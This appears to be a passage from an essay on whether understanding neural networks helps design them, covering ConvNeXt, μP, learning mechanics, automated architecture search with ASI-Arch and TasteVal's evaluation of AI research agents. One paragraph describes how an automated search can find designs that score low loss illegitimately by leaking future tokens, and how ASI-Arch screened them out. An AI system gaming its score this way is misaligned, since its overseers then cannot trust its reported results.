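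*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) separated these factors. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 with a transformer's recipe raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. The team then changed the network one step at a time, with larger filters, fewer normalization layers and other features borrowed from transformers, and kept the changes that helped. The resulting CNN, ConvNeXt, reached 82.1%, compared with 81.3% for Swin, a vision transformer that needs about the same computation. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to CNNs trained on about four billion images. The best reached 90.4% on ImageNet, close to published results for transformers trained with similar amounts of computation.

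So neither convolution nor attention was the main limit on accuracy on this benchmark. Architecture still mattered, since more than half of ConvNeXt's improvement over the old ResNet-50 came from design changes. Equally accurate networks can also work differently, as the two ViT-B/16 models showed.

The result also doesn't extend to language. In Narang and colleagues' experiment, replacing attention with lightweight convolution lowered the SuperGLUE score by more than eight points. The research on recall suggests this is because a convolution with fixed weights can't look up a name at an unpredictable distance. Two architectures may therefore be interchangeable on one task but perform very differently on another, and a designer who knows what each can do will be better able to predict when this will happen.

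### The bitter lesson

In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. This is more specific than the common summary that bigger models always win. Researchers tend to work as if the amount of computation available were fixed, in which case the best way to improve a system is to add human knowledge. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it do better.

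Sutton also argues that when designers build in how people think they solve a problem, the system improves at first, but progress then levels off and the built-in knowledge gets in the way. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommends instead building in general methods, above all search and learning, that let a system make its own discoveries.

This is a good argument against writing rules for recognising a cat's ear, but it applies less directly to interpretability. The finding that an attention head needs a way to do nothing is about how networks compute, and the resulting gate contains no facts about language. Similarly, a layer built for recall leaves the network to learn what to look up. Both designs can benefit from more computation as much as any other layer. The lesson counts against premise 4 in one respect, because it predicts that programs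 searching through designs will eventually do better than people who study networks and improve them by hand.

Scale also limits trial and error. A company can compare hundreds of small models but can afford to train its largest model only once or a few times, so it must choose many settings without testing them at full size.

### μP: choosing the learning rate without a full-size trial

The learning rate is one such setting. Training breaks down if it is too high and wastes computation if it is too low. The best value for a narrow network is usually too high for a wide one. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, corrects for width using rules that Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived from a mathematical theory of very wide networks.

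The main idea is easiest to see in a single unit that adds up n inputs, each of size about 1, after multiplying them by weights. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel and the sum grows only with √n. Designers allow for this by giving the weights a starting size of about 1/√n, which keeps the sum near 1. But a training step moves all the weights in directions that push the sum the same way, so their effects add up without cancelling. Adam, a common optimizer, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η. One step therefore changes the sum by about

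change = n × η

With 256 inputs and η = 0.001, the change is about 0.26. In a network 16 times wider, with 4,096 inputs, the same learning rate changes the sum by about 4.1, roughly four times its usual size of 1. μP divides the learning rate by 16, to 0.0000625, which brings the change back to about 0.26. An engineer who found that 0.001 works best for the narrow network can expect 0.0000625 to work well for the wide one. μP has separate rules for the input and output layers, where the numbers scale differently, and for attention, where it divides scores by d instead of √d.

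In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the resulting settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. It outperformed the published model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much computation as the full training run. Here theory replaced many expensive trials, which supports the part of premise 3 about the cost of trial and error.

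The practical success goes beyond the theory, which describes what happens as width approaches infinity. That doesn't by itself guarantee that the best learning rate will be nearly the same at widths of 256 and 4,096. The width rules also don't determine how settings should change with longer training or more layers. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) also questions the explanation. In large language models, the assumption that the effects of a step add up held only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, the penalty on large weights, was mainly what kept changes comparable across widths. So the rule may succeed partly for a different reason than its inventors thought, as batch normalization did.

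### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues give the transfer of settings from small to large models as one example of theory already helping engineers, along with scaling laws and optimizers that came out of theory. They believe a broader theory is emerging and propose to call it learning mechanics, because it describes how a network's weights move during training much as mechanics describes how objects move under forces. They list five kinds of evidence for it:

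- simplified networks whose training researchers can solve exactly, such as deep networks without nonlinear steps
- limits, such as infinite width, in which behaviour becomes simpler
- simple empirical laws, including scaling laws
- theories of training settings, including μP
- behaviour that recurs across different networks and tasks

They want the theory to start from first principles and make numerical predictions that experiments can prove wrong. It would describe averages and totals while leaving out most of the detail, as a theory of gases describes pressure without tracking each molecule. They also expect it to fail for many small or specially constructed networks.

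Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two fields to help each other. The difference between them matters for design. Engineers can use μP to set the learning rate for a wide network, but it doesn't show whether the network adds with the clock or the pizza algorithm. Its success is evidence that understanding can beat trial and error, but not that designers need to know a network's strategy. It supports a broad version of premise 3 but gives little support to premise 4.

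LeCun used the steam engine and the aeroplane to argue that inventions come before theories. Simon and colleagues use the same two examples and agree about the order, but they add that aerodynamics then made better aircraft possible. On that view, deep learning may be at an early stage, where trial and error still works well and no theory is good enough to replace it. Their evidence for this view is promising, but no one has yet derived a leading architecture from such a theory.

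### Programs that search for architectures

Olah accepted that a rival approach, automated search, could prove him wrong. Earlier searches chose from a set of designs that people had defined, and their results were mixed. The Evolved Transformer, found by such a search, had a slightly higher loss than the original Transformer in Narang and colleagues' test. Another search, Primer, produced an ungated feed-forward layer that squares positive values and sets negative ones to zero. In Zhao and colleagues' test, this layer beat SwiGLU by 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters and by 0.9 at 3 billion. However, the first difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the second is based on only one run of each layer.

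Language models have removed the need for a fixed set of designs, because they can write new ones as code. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe ASI-Arch, a system that searched for better forms of linear attention. The paper's first title, under which *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites it, was *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. One AI agent proposes a design and writes the code, another trains the model and fixes errors, and a third analyses the result for the next round. The score that guides the search is

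fitness = ⅓ (improvement in loss + improvement on benchmarks + rating by a language model)

with each part scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet, the starting point. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as better than the existing designs. They then trained five at 1.3 billion. The whole project took about 20,000 hours of GPU time.

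A program that searches for designs with low loss may find one that achieves it illegitimately. A language model that can see later tokens, for instance, will predict them almost perfectly. ASI-Arch discarded designs whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because they probably leaked information. At 340 million parameters, it also changed the later tokens in a text and checked that the model's internal values for earlier tokens stayed the same.

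The table gives average accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters. The search used the development tests to choose designs and did not use the new tests.

| Model | Development tests | New tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.8 | 44.7 | 51.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.1 | 44.3 | 50.5 |
| Mamba2 | 56.5 | 44.6 | 51.4 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.3 | 45.0 | 52.0 |
| Average of the five designs | 56.5 | 45.0 | 51.6 |

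The best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. But both gains are small. On Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks, at a similar model size, a difference below half a point could be noise, and two of the five designs gained less than that. A single test can also move the average by about half a point. Gated DeltaNet scored below plain DeltaNet mainly because it got 54.0 on BoolQ, a reading test, compared with DeltaNet's 60.6. The five designs gained 0.77 points on the tests used during the search but only 0.29 on new ones, as one would expect if the search had partly adapted to its tests.

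The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42% to 99% more memory. Every model trained on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet could have trained on more text in the time the new designs took.

ASI-Arch combined search with human understanding, because it had access to a library of about 150 ideas from 100 research papers. A language model attributed 49% of the ideas in the 105 best designs to this library, 45% to lessons from earlier experiments and only 7% to original thinking. The best designs mostly combined gates and convolutions, both of which people had already found useful. Some of the combinations seem to have general value. When the system turned its findings into design rules and applied them to three other families of models, all three improved, by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points.

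Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a similar loop to improve any computer program that another program can score. It found a faster way to do a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, which shortened that training by about 1%. A speedup like this is easy to verify, but a new architecture is harder to judge because its benefits may depend on the model's size, the amount of text or the choice of benchmark.

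Later projects check their results more carefully. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives competing designs equal computing budgets, inspects their code and tests several abilities, to catch designs that improve one score without making the model better in general. The paper acknowledges that these precautions do not guarantee that a result is correct or new. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies automated research to training data and training algorithms as well as architecture. Its architecture results, 105 successes in 1,773 rounds, match those of ASI-Arch exactly, so they probably come from the same search and are not independent confirmation.

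### AI systems that choose experiments

If AI systems can pick better experiments than people, trial and error will become much more efficient. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI systems with human experts on eight research tasks, such as training a language model or selecting its training data. The system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed AI coder ran them on one H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computation. The experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt at each task was the baseline.

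Jaffe and Sherburn report a compute multiplier, which is the expert baseline's computing time divided by the time the AI system needs to reach the same score. A system that needs half the computing time has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months.

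None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was missing from the existing literature. The human experts didn't invent any either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known method, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. The result therefore doesn't show that AI can only recombine known ideas. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not have required it.

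The best experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at recognising noise. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. An AI system that does research this way could fill the literature with the kind of modification that failed Narang and colleagues' test, much faster than people did.

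These systems also do best when they have a clear score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Judging which problems are worth working on is harder still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and people agree with each other an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI research proposals with work that people later published, and found that the models matched the published work's broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

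In TasteVal, models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier scores from the same projects, and predicted the next score. They have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that randomness allows. A designer who can predict the effect of a change this way knows something useful, even without an account of the network's internal steps. But the experiments came from the same small tasks, so the result doesn't show that models could predict the effect of an unfamiliar layer in a much larger network.

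Such progress raises the objection that people needn't work on learning mechanics or interpretability, because AI systems may explain neural networks first. That might change who does the research, but if a theory discovered by an AI led to better architectures, it would still support the claim that understanding helps design. Simon and colleagues also give a reason for wanting a theory, whoever discovers it. Governments will probably need to regulate powerful AI, and it is hard to write rules for a technology that nobody can describe clearly.
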